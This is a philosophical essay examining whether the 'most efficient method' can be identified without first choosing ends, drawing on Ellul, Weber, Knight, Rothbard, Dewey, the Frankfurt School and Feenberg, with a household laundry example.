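# Whether "the most efficient method" is determinate without a prior choice of ends

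## Ellul's claim that the most efficient method leaves no choice

Efficiency is the ratio of what a method yields to what it uses up, such as kilometres per litre, patients per nurse or parts per hour. Engineers, managers and civil servants compare methods by such ratios, and they tend to assume that any competent person would adopt the method with the best one. Some philosophers and historians of technology think that measurement is enough to identify the most efficient method, and that all that remains is to use it. Others reply that nobody can compute the ratio before deciding which results and resources to count, so a person who recommends "the most efficient method" has already chosen an end, perhaps without noticing.

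Jacques Ellul (1912–1994), a French sociologist and Protestant theologian, argued that measurement leaves nothing to choose. He wrote his main work around 1950 and published it in 1954 as *La technique ou l'enjeu du siècle*; the English translation, *The Technological Society*, followed in 1964. The book is about *la technique*, by which Ellul meant much more than machinery. A translator's note in Ellul's *The Technological Bluff* (1990) restates his definition of technique as all the methods, in any field, that people have reached by reasoning and that have "absolute efficiency". Filing systems, advertising campaigns and ways of drilling recruits all count. He thought that people in modern societies were losing the power to decide how to do things, and he wrote the book to warn them while they could still react.

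### The argument for automatism

Ellul begins from "the one best way", a slogan of the scientific management movement of the early twentieth century. In *The Technological Society*, he says that once people have measured and calculated everything about a method, and it is plainly the most efficient of all those used so far or now proposed, the technical movement becomes "self-directing". He calls this process automatism.

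Ellul rests his claim mainly on a comparison with arithmetic. Nobody chooses whether 4 is greater than 3, and he holds that nobody chooses which of two technical methods is better once someone has measured their results. He also says that an operation surgeons could not perform before and can perform now "is not an object of choice", because it simply exists. He describes the human being as "a device for recording effects and results" who can decide only for the most efficient technique, and he thinks a machine could make the same selection.

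The arithmetic and the operation illustrate different things, though. Comparing 4 with 3 means comparing two quantities on one scale. The alternative to the new operation is to leave the patient alone, so the operation isn't ranked against another method on a scale; it simply works now, when before it didn't. Ellul (1980) bases the choice between methods on "the efficiency or dimension of the results achieved" in *The Technological System*, a sequel first published in French in 1977, whose translator writes "technology" for *technique*. Going faster or producing more is enough, and he doesn't mention what the extra speed or output requires. His French word *efficacité* can mean either that a method works or that it works economically, which may partly explain why he moves so easily between the two.

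In the 2013 collection *Jacques Ellul and the Technological Society in the 21st Century*, the sociologist George Ritzer raises a different objection to these passages. Ellul writes that technique selects the means, and Ritzer calls this close to a caricature of reification, the mistake of treating something people made as though it could act. The objection is fair to Ellul's 1954 wording, but by 1977 he had become more careful. He wrote that everything happens "as if" technique had its own force of progression, and he disclaimed any mystique of a new being. This later account, in which people formally choose but could not have chosen otherwise, is harder to dismiss and is the one worth testing.

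### Where Ellul qualifies the claim

On the same pages of *The Technological Society*, Ellul says several things that are hard to reconcile with the arithmetic. He grants that people sometimes give up a method that is excellent by one standard, but says they do so only because closer analysis has shown it to be less efficient "from another point of view". His examples, repeated in the sequel, are the breaking up of large factories after firms had concentrated production as far as they could, and the abandonment of record output in favour of productivity that is lower per worker but steadier. Ellul takes such cases as confirming his claim, since people are still only perfecting the method. But whether 4 is greater than 3 does not depend on a point of view. A manager who cares about both output per worker and steadiness, and who finds that they favour different methods, needs a reason to go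 by one rather than the other, and the figures for output and steadiness do not provide it.

He also writes that technical means defeat the alternatives "if a desired result is stipulated". Under this condition, methods are compared only after somebody has stipulated a result.

Ellul also remarks that technical activity is superior from the viewpoint that "most interests modern man", which is yield, or roughly how much comes out for what goes in. This may well be true of modern people, but establishing it would require studying what they care about rather than measuring methods. Ellul knew that other populations had cared about other things. *Are We Still Pursuing Efficiency?* (Wha-Chul Son, 2013) quotes later conversations in which he remarked on how little efficiency counted as a deciding notion in the old techniques.

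With its qualifications restored, Ellul's claim has a logical part and a sociological part. The logical part is that when methods are compared on a single agreed scale, nobody chooses the result. The sociological part is that modern people have agreed on the scale, or act as though they had. Most of the dispute is about whether the logical part alone can show that the most efficient method leaves no choice.

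In the sequel, Ellul now allows automatism "a large measure of indetermination" and says that several technical possibilities are always available when a technology is new. His example is nuclear reactors, for which the United States chose enriched uranium fuel while France and Britain chose natural uranium, partly because they wanted plutonium for a bomb. After much testing and spending, he says, everyone had to admit that enriched uranium was the only usable formula for making electricity. He concludes that people who follow purely technical reasons end up with the best choice and that politics leads them astray. His claim about enriched uranium is too strong, since Canada was by then running commercial power stations on natural uranium. The example also shows a change of ends at least as clearly as a technical verdict, because a government that wants both plutonium and electricity is not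 making a mistake about electricity when it picks a reactor that supplies both.

Another of Ellul's examples is the conflict between roadside trees and the speed of cars. He says that trees are more and more necessary to health, yet the authorities cut them down in huge numbers to clear the approaches to highways. They do not deliberate, he says, because "the option was taken in advance". That may describe the highway authority accurately, but it also means that a choice in favour of speed was made earlier.

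Ellul did not regard any of this as a retreat. In the foreword to *The Technological Bluff*, dated October 1986, he wrote that events had fully confirmed his first account and that he had nothing to correct or modify. Son, who is sympathetic, concedes that Ellul never worked out what he meant by efficiency, and proposes reading him as saying that people in a technological society justify everything *in the name of* efficiency, whether or not anyone has done the calculation. On this reading, the word's vagueness is part of what Ellul was diagnosing. This saves much of Ellul's social criticism but gives up the comparison with 3 and 4, because a label that people can attach to almost any method does not identify a single method.

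### Six terms and a load of washing

The argument depends on distinguishing a few terms, which a household chore can illustrate. Suppose a household has six kilograms of wet clothes and wants them dry by bedtime. Having dry clothes by bedtime is the *end*, meaning a result that people want for its own sake or treat as settled while they compare ways of getting it. (The household presumably wants dry clothes in order to wear them, but it doesn't reconsider that when choosing how to dry them.) It can use a tumble dryer or a drying rack with an electric fan. Both belong to *technique* in Ellul's sense, since people worked them out deliberately with a view to efficiency. To use invented numbers, the dryer takes 2 kilowatt-hours of electricity and 5 minutes of someone's work, while the rack and fan take half a kilowatt-hour and 15 minutes of work.

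*Effectiveness* is whether, or how far, a method achieves the end, regardless of the resources it uses. The two methods are equally effective if both get everything dry by bedtime, but the rack is less effective if it leaves the jeans damp, however much electricity it saves.

*Efficiency* is the ratio of a counted result to the counted resources used to get it. Here the household has at least two ratios to look at:

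| Method | Clothes dried per kilowatt-hour | Clothes dried per minute of work |
|---|---|---|
| Tumble dryer | 3 kg | 1.2 kg |
| Rack with fan | 12 kg | 0.4 kg |

The rack is four times as efficient with electricity, and the dryer is three times as efficient with work. Each column is a *measure*, the quantity by which someone scores the methods. Ellul's remark about 3 and 4 applies within either column.

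A *proxy* is a measure people use in place of an end that is harder to observe. The dryer cannot detect whether a shirt is fit to wear, so it measures moisture where the clothes touch the drum and stops when the reading falls far enough. The reading usually matches how dry the clothes are, but a thick towel rolled up on itself can still be wet in the middle when the sensor registers dry.

### Three questions that "the most efficient method" runs together

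Someone who asks whether there is a most efficient method could be asking any of the following.

1. Is there a best method once the end and all the costs are fixed? The household wants six kilograms dry by bedtime, and it has put a price on every kilowatt-hour, every minute and anything else it cares about.
2. Is there a best method when people have listed the relevant criteria but not weighted them? The household cares about electricity and about work, and has not said how many minutes a kilowatt-hour is worth.
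3. Is there a best method when nobody has given an end? No one has said whether the household wants dry clothes, a hot dinner or a quiet evening, and the question is whether some course of action would be better all the same.

How far Ellul's claim holds depends on how much must be specified before one method is best. If someone must first fix the end and the costs, his arithmetic is correct, but whoever fixes them is still making a choice. That person has much less to decide if a best method often exists once the criteria are listed, without being weighted. If a best method exists even with no end given, Ellul's claim would hold fully, and this would fit his view that in modern societies means have displaced ends. His further claim that those who adopt technique defeat those who refuse it suggests one way this might happen, since survival would then be the unstated end.

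### What an efficiency figure can leave open

People rarely say "efficient" with a full specification attached. Four things can go unstated, and Ellul's own writing touches on each of them.

Which method is most efficient depends partly on which results are counted. The household might count all dry clothes, or only those that have not shrunk. Son asks whether a calculation of a smartphone's efficiency should count being able to check e-mail anywhere or the time its owner spends downloading applications. Ellul's highway authority counts speed but not health.

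Two households that agree exactly on the result can still disagree about which costs to count. One may not count the work of hanging up shirts as a cost, especially if the person deciding is not the one who does it. In *The Technological Bluff* Ellul complains that politicians, the media and technicians credit techniques with successes "without regard for the cost or utility or risk". He could hardly make that complaint unless there were costs that people usually leave out.

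An efficiency calculation also depends on its system boundary, which determines which inputs, outputs and side effects are included. The rack releases a few litres of water into the flat's air. If mould grows and the landlord pays to remove it, drying clothes has a cost that doesn't appear in the household's accounts. The philosopher Stanley Carpenter, whom Son quotes, held that every calculation of efficiency "involves the drawing of boundaries". Ellul came close to agreeing when he said, in a passage Son also cites, that true efficiency has to take into account a machine's adaptation to its environment as well as its rational aspect.

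The last is the time frame. The purchase price of the dryer is irrelevant over one evening but may outweigh the cost of the electricity over ten years. When Ellul compared economic systems, he insisted on asking which was most efficient "at the present moment", and thought it meant nothing that liberal capitalism had been extraordinarily efficient a century earlier. He also believed that nobody can foresee all the consequences of a technical action, from which Son infers that nobody can calculate a technology's efficiency over the long run. If so, this conflicts with Ellul's premise that automatism begins when people have measured everything, since they can never do that over a long enough period.

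Conceptual analysis and mathematics bear on which of the three questions has an answer in principle. Measurement studies show how far actual rankings move when someone changes the costs, the boundary or the time frame. Evidence on where measures come from in practice, and on what happens to an end when people or machines pursue the measure instead, comes from historical cases, market and evolutionary competition, organisations that manage by numbers, and experiments on AI systems trained on proxies.

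## Conceptual arguments: what a claim of efficiency presupposes

Ellul could compare methods as easily as 4 and 3 only because he assumed a scale on which to place them. Physics seems to supply such a scale for engines. De Cózar-Escalante's encyclopedia article *Efficiency* traces the modern concept to the second half of the nineteenth century, when engineers began to describe an engine's performance as the ratio of the useful work it did to the heat energy it used. Economists borrowed the ratio, and in the twentieth century it spread to politics and public administration. Several economists have argued that even the engine's ratio, the efficiency measure that should be most free of value judgements, depends on one because it counts only "useful" work.

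### Useful output

No machine creates or destroys energy. Of every 100 units of energy in a car's petrol, perhaps 30 turn the crankshaft and the other 70 leave as heat, so total output equals total input. The same would be true of a much worse engine. Boulding (1961), in *Some Difficulties in the Concept of Economic Input*, points out that if all the input reappears as output, the ratio between them is always one and is useless for comparing processes. An engineer gets an informative ratio only by weighting the outputs. Boulding describes the weights as a kind of price system, in which a unit of available energy (roughly, energy that can do mechanical work) has a price of 1 and a unit of unavailable energy has a price of 0. With these weights, the car engine is 30 per cent efficient.

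Frank Knight, one of the founders of the Chicago school of economics, taught his students that they should care about the ratio of useful output to total output, and that this ratio meant nothing without some measure of usefulness. In *Efficiency*, an entry in an economics encyclopedia, Heyne argues more bluntly that every process is perfectly efficient from a strictly physical standpoint, so terms such as "technical efficiency" are meaningless.

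The distinction between available and unavailable energy is not a matter of taste, because the second law of thermodynamics limits how much work anyone can get out of lukewarm exhaust gas. Weighting available energy at 1 and unavailable energy at 0 is therefore not arbitrary for somebody who wants work. But in January a driver also wants a warm cabin, and the car's heater takes its warmth from the engine. If the driver counts that heat as output, the engine's efficiency goes up, although the engine is running exactly as it did before. A physicist can work out how much of each kind of output the engine produces, but somebody still has to decide which kinds to count.

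Boulding found the same difficulty in company accounts. Every pound of revenue goes to a supplier, a worker, a lender or an owner. If an accountant treats all of these payments as costs, revenue divided by cost is one for every firm. Accountants avoid this by counting some of the money as profit, so the ratio becomes 1 plus profit divided by cost. If a bakery takes in £100 and pays £30 for flour and fuel, £60 in wages and £10 to its owner, its ratio is 100 to 90. If the bakers owned the bakery, they might regard their wages as part of its purpose rather than as a cost. The ratio would then be 100 to 30, even though the bakery made the same bread in the same way.

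### Knight against the technicians

Knight's political target was Thorstein Veblen, an American economist who had accused business owners of holding down output to keep prices up. Veblen wanted society to take industry away from financiers and put technicians in charge. The technicians would aim to produce goods rather than to make money, as the financiers had.

Knight (1923), in *The Ethics of Competition*, argues that society cannot choose between more goods and more value, because an economy produces more than one kind of good and nobody can add boots to bread without a unit of value. If a town goes from 10 pairs of boots and 50 loaves to 8 pairs and 70 loaves, its output has risen if a pair of boots is worth fewer than ten loaves and fallen if it is worth more. Knight then considers how much labour and material each field should get. He says that military experts would use all of it for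 the army and navy, and that medical men could use all of it, and more, for health. He concludes that managing a society is entirely a value problem and that technical efficiency is "a meaningless combination of words". DBx, who reprints the passage on the economics blog Cafe Hayek, agrees and complains that introductory economics courses still fail to teach it.

Knight is surely right that medical training does not equip anyone to say how much of a country's labour should go to medicine. He is less convincing about Veblen's own complaint. If a boot factory stands idle while its workers look for jobs, technicians could produce more boots without giving up any bread. People could agree that this was an improvement without pricing boots in loaves, provided they also agreed that the workers' lost free time was no great loss. So Knight's objection is decisive only where more of one thing means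 less of another.

Knight also did not think that the market determines what people ought to want. In the outline of his article, he grants that competition is an efficient incentive for getting things done, then raises "the question of what things".

### Weber's conditions

In a 1917 essay on ethical neutrality, available in English in *The Methodology of the Social Sciences*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) tried to state exactly when someone may call a method the best on technical grounds alone. He used "technique" almost as broadly as Ellul later would, to cover rational action in politics, education and propaganda as well as in workshops.

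According to Weber, we can call a means "technically most correct" without ambiguity only if the economic end and the social context are both settled. The available means must also be identical in every respect that matters to anyone's values, except how certain they are to work, how quickly they work and how much they produce. Two models of tumble dryer might meet this condition, but the tumble dryer and the drying rack don't, because the dryer is noisy and the rack makes the flat damp.

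Even these very demanding conditions do not guarantee a single answer. One dryer may be faster and the other less likely to break down. Weber himself says in the same essay that technically rational principles conflict, and that people can reach a compromise only from the standpoint of their concrete interests, never from an "objective" one. His conditions therefore pick out a single best method only if one method is at least as good as its rivals in certainty, speed and quantity, or if somebody has said how much speed a given amount of certainty is worth.

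Weber tests the idea on a claim by the economist Robert Liefmann, who regarded it as objectively correct in economic terms for producers to destroy part of their stock when the price has fallen below the cost of production. As an invented example, suppose farmers have grown 1,000 tonnes of potatoes at a cost of £100 a tonne. If they sell the whole crop, the price is £80 a tonne and they take £80,000. If they plough 400 tonnes back into the ground, the remaining 600 sell at £150 a tonne and they take £90,000. Which method is better therefore depends on whether we measure the revenue or the food that each tonne grown provides.

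Weber does not simply say that Liefmann chose the wrong ratio. He lists what Liefmann had to take for granted in order to use the word "objectively":

- Liefmann treats producers and consumers as if they lived for ever. Real people may or may not care about what happens to a business after their death, and Weber thinks the assumption fits a childless worker particularly badly.
- He ignores class. The most profitable distribution of capital and labour depends partly on who holds power, and it can leave some groups less able to buy what they need.
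- He ignores lasting conflicts of interest between political groups, and so turns the argument for free trade from a useful analytical device into a value judgement.

Someone could avoid the last problem by imagining the whole world economy as a single political unit. Weber says critics should then direct their objections at the market itself, because an economy that did not supply people through a competitive market would have no reason to withhold goods it had already produced. He accepts Liefmann's conclusion if unchanging people with fixed wants have a lasting interest in profit, private capitalism supplies those wants through an entirely free market, and a disinterested state only guarantees the law. He thinks the conclusion is then self-evident because only a technical problem remains.

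Veblen called this sort of withholding sabotage. He and Liefmann could have agreed on every tonne and pound in the example and still disagreed about whether the farmers had done well, because they would have been judging by different results.

### Formal and substantive rationality

Weber later named the two things that differ in the potato case. In *Economy and Society*, whose first part came out in English as *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1947), he defines the *formal rationality* of economic activity as the extent to which people can and do calculate it in numbers. Its *substantive rationality* is how well it provides a given group of people with goods, judged by some set of ultimate values. These values might be social equality, a hierarchy of ranks or the power of a state at war, and Weber says there are indefinitely many others.

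The farmers can keep exact accounts whether they sell all their potatoes or destroy some, so the two plans may be equally rational in the formal sense. Whether destroying potatoes is substantively rational depends on whether the standard is farm incomes or cheap food. Weber calls money the most "efficient" means of economic accounting (the inverted commas are his). The end is easy to identify here, since he means that money makes calculation easiest.

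Jon Elster, in his chapter of *The Cambridge Companion to Weber*, edited by Turner (2000), warns against treating formal rationality as a kind of skill in matching means to ends. It is a property of economic, legal and bureaucratic systems, and consists in their being calculable and predictable. A society could therefore become far more calculable without becoming any better at achieving anything in particular. This matters for Ellul, whose argument begins from people having measured and calculated everything about a method, which by itself is only formal rationality. (Herbert Marcuse, a critical theorist, later argued that formal rationality is not even neutral between rulers and ruled.)

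### What a means costs

The useful-output argument concerns the numerator of the ratio. Weber has another argument, about the denominator, that is harder to answer by specifying the end more carefully.

Weber's example is a machine part that a workshop could make out of iron or platinum. As long as there is enough of both metals for the job, he treats the choice as purely technical. The workshop considers which metal gives the better result and which requires less labour and other comparable resources, and it ignores all other wants. But platinum is scarce, and any used in this part is unavailable for other uses. Once the workshop takes this into account, it is making an economic decision. Weber concludes that the comparative cost of different means to a single end ultimately depends on how useful they are for *other* ends, and he adds that this is particularly true of labour.

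So even after the workshop has settled on one end, it cannot work out what each method costs without knowing what else people could do with the platinum and the workers' time, and how much those other uses matter. In a planned economy, someone would have to ask which wants are more urgent. In a market economy, the workshop looks at the price, which reflects what other buyers would pay. Other people's ends therefore enter the engineer's calculation through the price, even though multiplying grams by price may seem entirely technical to the engineer.

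When efficiency is measured in money, people's wants count in proportion to the money they have. Heyne openly accepts that the valuations that count are those of people willing and able to pay. He discusses the stock example of a rich widow who outbids the mother of an underfed baby for scarce milk so that she can wash her diamonds. On the money measure, the milk has gone to its most efficient use. Heyne finds the example strained and thinks that market economies almost always end up supplying both women. He also argues that every concept of efficiency needs some measure of value, and that no alternative to money lets millions of strangers compare so many different wants. That may be a good reason to use money for many purposes, but it is still a reason for choosing one scale over others, and it rests on the value of getting strangers to cooperate.

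The British economist Lionel Robbins built this distinction into his account of what economics is about. *The Origins of Lionel Robbins's Essay on the Nature and Significance* (Howson 2020) traces the sources of his definition of economics as the study of how people pursue their ends using scarce means that have other possible uses. In the essay, Robbins (1932) says that a technical problem involves one end and many means, while an economic problem involves many of both. Knight similarly describes the economic problem as one of comparing and combining competing ends as well as procedures, in a 1944 paper quoted by the blog Cafe Hayek (2026).

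Efficiency has little relevance to Robbins's technical problem if we take the problem literally. A household that cared only about dry clothes would have no reason to save electricity unless it had too little to dry everything. Real households save electricity because they want to use the power, or the money, for something else. Most problems that people call technical are therefore economic in Robbins's sense, and somebody has already settled the other ends or let prices stand in for them. Robbins did not want people to stop making such calculations. He thought even a figure for national income rests on conventional assumptions, and he saw no objection to computing one as long as people remember this.

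### Rothbard's free-market version

Murray Rothbard, an Austrian-school economist who wanted to replace the state with private property and free exchange, complained that efficiency hides a choice of ends. People often associate this complaint with critics of capitalism, but Rothbard directed it at other economists who favoured markets. *The Myth of Efficiency* (1979) attacks the idea that law should aim to minimise costs to society as a whole.

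Rothbard asks whose ends the law would serve. Suppose that some people want to enslave or kill a minority. They would want their programme carried out as efficiently as possible, while the intended victims would hope for as much inefficiency as possible. An economist might treat the minority's presence as an externality, a cost that falls on its neighbours, but the standard remedy would then have the minority pay its neighbours enough to be left alive. Rothbard doubts that anyone could call this remedy value-free, and it is hard to disagree. Anyone who excludes the would-be killers' satisfaction from the calculation has already made a moral judgement.

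Rothbard's view of cost is more radical than Weber's. He holds that the cost of an action is the value a person places, just before deciding, on the best alternative they give up. Nobody else can observe this cost, and it disappears once the person has acted. He imagines a strong swimmer who lets somebody drown. A court might suppose that a rescue would have cost the swimmer almost nothing, but the drowning person may have been an old enemy, and the court cannot know how much the swimmer would have hated saving him. If Rothbard is right, nobody can add up costs across people, and the market price that Heyne relies on does not measure a social cost either.

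Rothbard also says that even a single person's actions are never efficient, because nobody has perfect knowledge of the future. This part of the argument fails because it treats "efficient" as "perfect". The rack can use electricity more efficiently than the dryer without being the best method anyone could devise, and a household can be wrong about which uses less. His conclusion does not need this step. He thinks people must settle questions of law and policy by ethical principles, above all justice, before efficiency can have any role. He defends free markets on those grounds.

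### A claim can be relative to an end and still be true

The dependence of efficiency on ends does not make it a matter of opinion. On the figures given earlier, a household that wants its clothes dry by bedtime for as little electricity as possible should use the rack and fan. This is true whoever says it, and a household that would rather save time does not make it false. Weber insisted on this, arguing that to call one measure the only means to a result is just to turn round a causal statement, which people can test. He gives the example of priestly healers who neglected tested herbs in order to drive out the demons they blamed for illness. They reasoned systematically from their beliefs, but he does not count this as progress towards correct treatment.

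Knight and Heyne therefore go too far when they call technical efficiency meaningless. The phrase is incomplete, just as "to the left" is incomplete until one says to the left of what.

A conditional claim of efficiency must name an end in its if-clause, but nobody has to want that end. Weber imagines engineers who use the most modern methods to manufacture ordinary air, as a kind of technical amusement. One way of making air could be more efficient than another even if nobody wanted the air. An end is logically prior to a claim of efficiency because the claim is incomplete without one, but nobody has to choose an end until someone drops the if-clause and recommends the method.

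People often call a method efficient without stating the end it serves. De Cózar-Escalante describes how efficiency turns from a descriptive concept into a prescriptive one when experts present a comparison of ratios as though it were already a decision. He cites Amory Lovins, an energy analyst, who objected that proposals for more efficient power stations overlooked the possibility of insulating buildings so that people needed less power. The engineers' recommendation could be bad even if their figures were accurate.

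The argument also does not show that ends are merely matters of taste. Someone who thinks reason can show that health matters more than speed can accept everything Boulding says about engines. Robbins wanted to separate economics from ethics, and relied partly on Weber's view that the study of means is neutral between ends and partly on Hume's principle that no "ought" follows from an "is". Mongin (2008), in *Robbins and the Separation of Ethics and Economics*, replies that neither argument has much to do with so strong a conclusion. Weber doubted that anyone could refute an ultimate value the way one refutes a mistake in arithmetic. But if there are facts about which ends are worth pursuing, people may discover some of their ends rather than choose them. A claim about the most efficient method would then not depend on anyone's choice, though it would still depend on an end.

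### Dewey on ends that change along the way

The American pragmatist philosopher John Dewey questioned whether ends come before means. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he uses Charles Lamb's comic tale about the discovery of roast pork. After a house burns down with pigs inside, people taste the meat, like it, and burn down more houses whenever they want more. If roast pork were a fixed end, their only mistake would be using a wasteful method. Dewey thinks the deeper absurdity is valuing an end apart from what it takes to get it and what it leads to.

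On Dewey's account, people start from some difficulty and form a provisional aim, which he calls an end-in-view. They find out what achieving it would involve, and often revise it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* explains that he looked for what justifies a value judgement within human conduct, not in a fixed external standard such as divine command or a purpose laid down by nature. People test their judgements about what is worth having by acting on them and living with the results.

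The household might set out to dry six kilograms of clothes by bedtime, find that the dryer is expensive and the rack is a nuisance, and realise that it needs only one school uniform by morning. By comparing methods, it would have found an end it prefers rather than a more efficient way of achieving its original one.

Rothbard also observes that people's ends change as they act, and gives this as another reason to call efficiency meaningless. Dewey would take it as a sign that people can learn what to want. Knight distrusted much of Dewey's philosophy but comes close to this view. In a line quoted by Econlib (2013), he denies that life is basically a striving for ends and says that people seek "bases for further striving".

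Dewey gives good reason to reject the idea that ends must be prior in time, since people do not generally settle their ends before they look at methods. The charge that every technical choice conceals an earlier choice of values is too simple if it implies that they do. But judgments of efficiency still depend logically on ends. The household had some end in view when it compared the dryer with the rack, and it had to compare them again when that end changed. It also needed some reason to prefer the new end, such as wanting less fuss. Some means also stay separate from the ends they serve. The owner of a house can value it without valuing the scaffolding, which the builders take down when the house is finished.

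If Dewey is right about how people deliberate, the people working on a technical project may make its value judgements over many small revisions, while thinking they are only solving technical problems. Afterwards, it may be impossible to say who chose the end, or when. This would help explain why the process looked automatic to Ellul. But Dewey's account also requires people to reconsider their aims when they see what they must give up to achieve them, and by Ellul's description the officials who felled roadside trees to speed up traffic did not.

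## Conceptual arguments: critical theorists on efficiency and power

Dewey expected people to revise their aims when they saw what they would have to give up to achieve them. The German philosopher Max Horkheimer (1895–1973) thought modern people had largely stopped believing that reasoning could help them revise their aims. Horkheimer helped found the Frankfurt School, a group of philosophers and sociologists who drew on Marx and called their work critical theory. He and his successors agreed that a method can be efficient only in relation to an end. They asked who sets that end and whether engineers build it into the machines.

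### Reason that cannot judge ends

Horkheimer writes in *Eclipse of Reason* (1947) that an ordinary person asked to explain what reason is will eventually say that reasonable things are useful. He calls this *subjective reason*, and later writers usually call it instrumental reason. People who reason this way look for good procedures to achieve purposes they more or less take for granted. If they ask whether a purpose is itself reasonable, they mean only whether it helps an individual or a community preserve itself.

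He contrasts this with *objective reason*, which he finds in Plato, Aristotle, the medieval scholastics and the German idealists. These philosophers believed the world has a rational order that includes human aims, so a person's life is more or less reasonable depending on how well it fits that order. They considered the search for good means only a small part of reason.

If subjective reason is the only kind, no aim is reasonable in itself. People can then reason about which of two aims is better only if both are means to a third. The household could compare dry clothes with a quiet evening by asking which does more for its members' health, but it would then be taking health for granted. Horkheimer thinks ideals such as justice and tolerance have lost their rational support in this way. If a powerful group finds that a dictatorship would serve its interests, the only reasonable objection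 anyone can offer is that it might harm those interests. In *The End of Reason*, an earlier essay, he observes that reason in this sense is as indispensable in modern war as in business.

Horkheimer accepts that efficiency depends on an end, but he does not find this reassuring. Someone who answers Ellul by asking "efficient for what?" assumes that people can reason about the answer, whereas Horkheimer thinks they have come to treat it as a matter of preference. He denies that Weber's substantive rationality solves this problem, because Weber did not believe that reason could choose between ultimate values.

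Horkheimer gives better evidence that people have lost faith in objective reason than that the faith was justified. He admits that the old concepts now sound mythological. Dewey's method offers some middle ground. It lets people criticise an end by looking at how pursuing it affects their other ends, and it doesn't require a rational order in the universe. This would not satisfy Horkheimer, since a contented dictator might pass the test. But it is often enough in disputes about technical methods, where the two sides may share many ends and not have looked at how pursuing one of them harms the others.

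### Control of nature and control of workers

Herbert Marcuse, another member of the Frankfurt School, thought that the problem lay in machines as well as in people's reasoning. He came to this view gradually, and still treated technique as politically neutral in 1941 (Marcuse 1941). In a later essay, included in *Negations* (1968), he argues that Weber's formal rationality appears purely formal but is not.

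Marcuse points out that if formal rationality is only numerical calculation, a fully planned economy should be more rational than a capitalist one, because private interests and market freedom limit what anyone can calculate. Weber disagreed because he held that modern industry technically requires workers who do not own the factories and tools they use, and an owner with authority over them. Marcuse replies that private ownership is a historical fact, which Weber has smuggled into his definition of economic reason. This is a little unfair, because Weber had another argument against planning. He thought that accountants need prices formed by real competition, and that planners who set prices by decree would have no good reason to trust their numbers.

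The philosopher Andrew Feenberg, Marcuse's former doctoral student, restates the charge in a way that avoids this problem. In *Democratic Rationalization*, he explains that Marcuse accuses Weber of confusing managers' control of labour with technology's control of nature. People in every society try to control nature, but managers under the wage system have a special need to control workers, because workers gain little from extra output. An assembly line controls workers by setting their pace. Feenberg says that it raises productivity by increasing control, and that a workers' cooperative whose members disciplined themselves would not see it as an advance.

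Feenberg's example of the assembly line is less clear than he suggests, because the line also saves walking and handling, which the members of a cooperative might be glad to avoid. He does not try to separate this saving from the gain that comes from controlling workers. But he is right that we cannot tell from an increase in output per hour how much of it comes from better control of materials and how much from closer control of people.

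Marcuse says that nothing is a means "as such", since even the most productive apparatus serves some end outside itself. He adds that purposes of domination are built into machines, and that the structure of technical reason could change so that it becomes a technique of liberation. In *An Ambiguous Critique of Technology*, Feenberg finds that Marcuse sometimes means that capitalism has distorted technical reason, and sometimes that technical reason is by nature suited to domination.

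Jürgen Habermas, a younger member of the school, answered Marcuse in his essay *Technology and Science as "Ideology"* (1968). He borrows the philosopher Arnold Gehlen's idea that people have built tools to take over the functions of their bodies, beginning with the hands and legs and ending with the brain. If so, technical development follows the structure of work, in which people act on something, see whether they have succeeded and adjust. Every society that lives by work has to do this, so Habermas sees no prospect of a different technical reason. Marcuse had hoped that people might treat nature as a partner. Habermas replies that partnership belongs to communication, which is a different kind of activity from work.

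Habermas warns against using technical standards to settle questions that people ought to discuss. In his later work he calls this colonisation. Kirkpatrick's book about Feenberg, *Technical politics* (2020), describes it as a process in which money and power steer activities that people should direct by reaching agreement.

Habermas makes a good case that there could not be a wholly different technical reason, since a lever multiplies force in the same way for a slave-owner and for a cooperative. But people can build many different machines from the same principles, and Feenberg objects in *From Essentialism to Constructivism* that Habermas does not distinguish between these machines. Habermas's argument also does little to help Ellul, because people can check whether their work has succeeded only if somebody has said what would count as success.

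### How a social choice enters a design

Feenberg keeps Marcuse's claim about machines but drops the demand for a new kind of reason. Kirkpatrick notes that Feenberg thinks people can reform technology without waiting for a reform of science. Feenberg developed the several parts of his theory over about thirty years.

Feenberg begins with *underdetermination*, the thesis that technical criteria leave several workable designs, so something else settles the choice. One reason is that a problem usually has more workable solutions than anybody needs, and the people involved pick one. Another is that people often change their minds about what the problem is while solving it. Feenberg considers this second reason more conclusive but also more difficult.

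His example is the Minitel, a home terminal that the French telephone company designed to give its subscribers access to databases. The company made it look like a telephone accessory because it feared that people would reject anything resembling office equipment. Some users decided they should be able to talk to one another on it, and many came to use it mainly for anonymous chat, looking for amusement, company or sex. An engineer who rated the Minitel by how quickly it retrieved information would have been measuring something that many of its users no longer cared much about.

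Feenberg also wants to explain why the same groups so often get the designs they want. *Critical Constructivism* attributes this to *operational autonomy*, the freedom of managers to make technical decisions without answering to the people affected. When large numbers of people work together, somebody has to coordinate them. In a capitalist firm, the managers who do this also choose the machines, and shareholders leave them alone as long as they meet their financial targets. Managers tend to choose machines that keep them in charge, so a method that would work well if workers selected their own coordinator may never be compared with the others. Managers who are free to ignore pollution will also judge some methods efficient that the neighbours would have rejected.

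Feenberg uses the term *formal bias* for cases where a system looks neutral in itself but systematically favours one group in the setting where people use it. This does not require anyone to be greedy or prejudiced. The bias may lie in the design, as with a pavement too narrow for wheelchairs, or in how people introduce the system. For example, an online booking form is fairly neutral, but a clinic would be using it in a biased way if many local patients had no internet access and the form was the only way to get an appointment.

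If engineers make such choices routinely, the choices become part of the *technical code*, Feenberg's name for the rule by which social demands enter a technology's standard design. Later engineers follow the code as ordinary good practice and may not know that anyone ever argued about it.

Capitalist and communist countries ran their factories in much the same way, as one would expect if measurement led everybody to the same methods. Feenberg sees this as a difficulty for his view, and replies that the Soviet Union adopted Western machines and management instead of developing its own. Ellul could still ask why Soviet planners thought the Western methods were worth copying. Feenberg could answer that Soviet managers also gave orders from above and so had similar reasons to want machines that kept workers in line. Both explanations fit the Soviet case. A better test would be a country whose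 workers ran the factories and could choose freely between machines that kept workers in line and machines that did not.

### Workable designs need not be equally efficient

Two pumps might both keep a mine dry, though one burns twice as much coal as the other. If coal is the only cost, the mine owner has nothing to deliberate about. Ellul could therefore accept a surplus of workable designs, as he did for new technologies, and still expect testing to identify the most efficient one.

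Feenberg says only that the alternatives are workable or viable. Kirkpatrick, summarising him, makes the stronger claim that they are "equally feasible" designs and "equally effective options". Even equally effective methods can differ in efficiency, as the dryer and the rack do when both get everything dry by bedtime.

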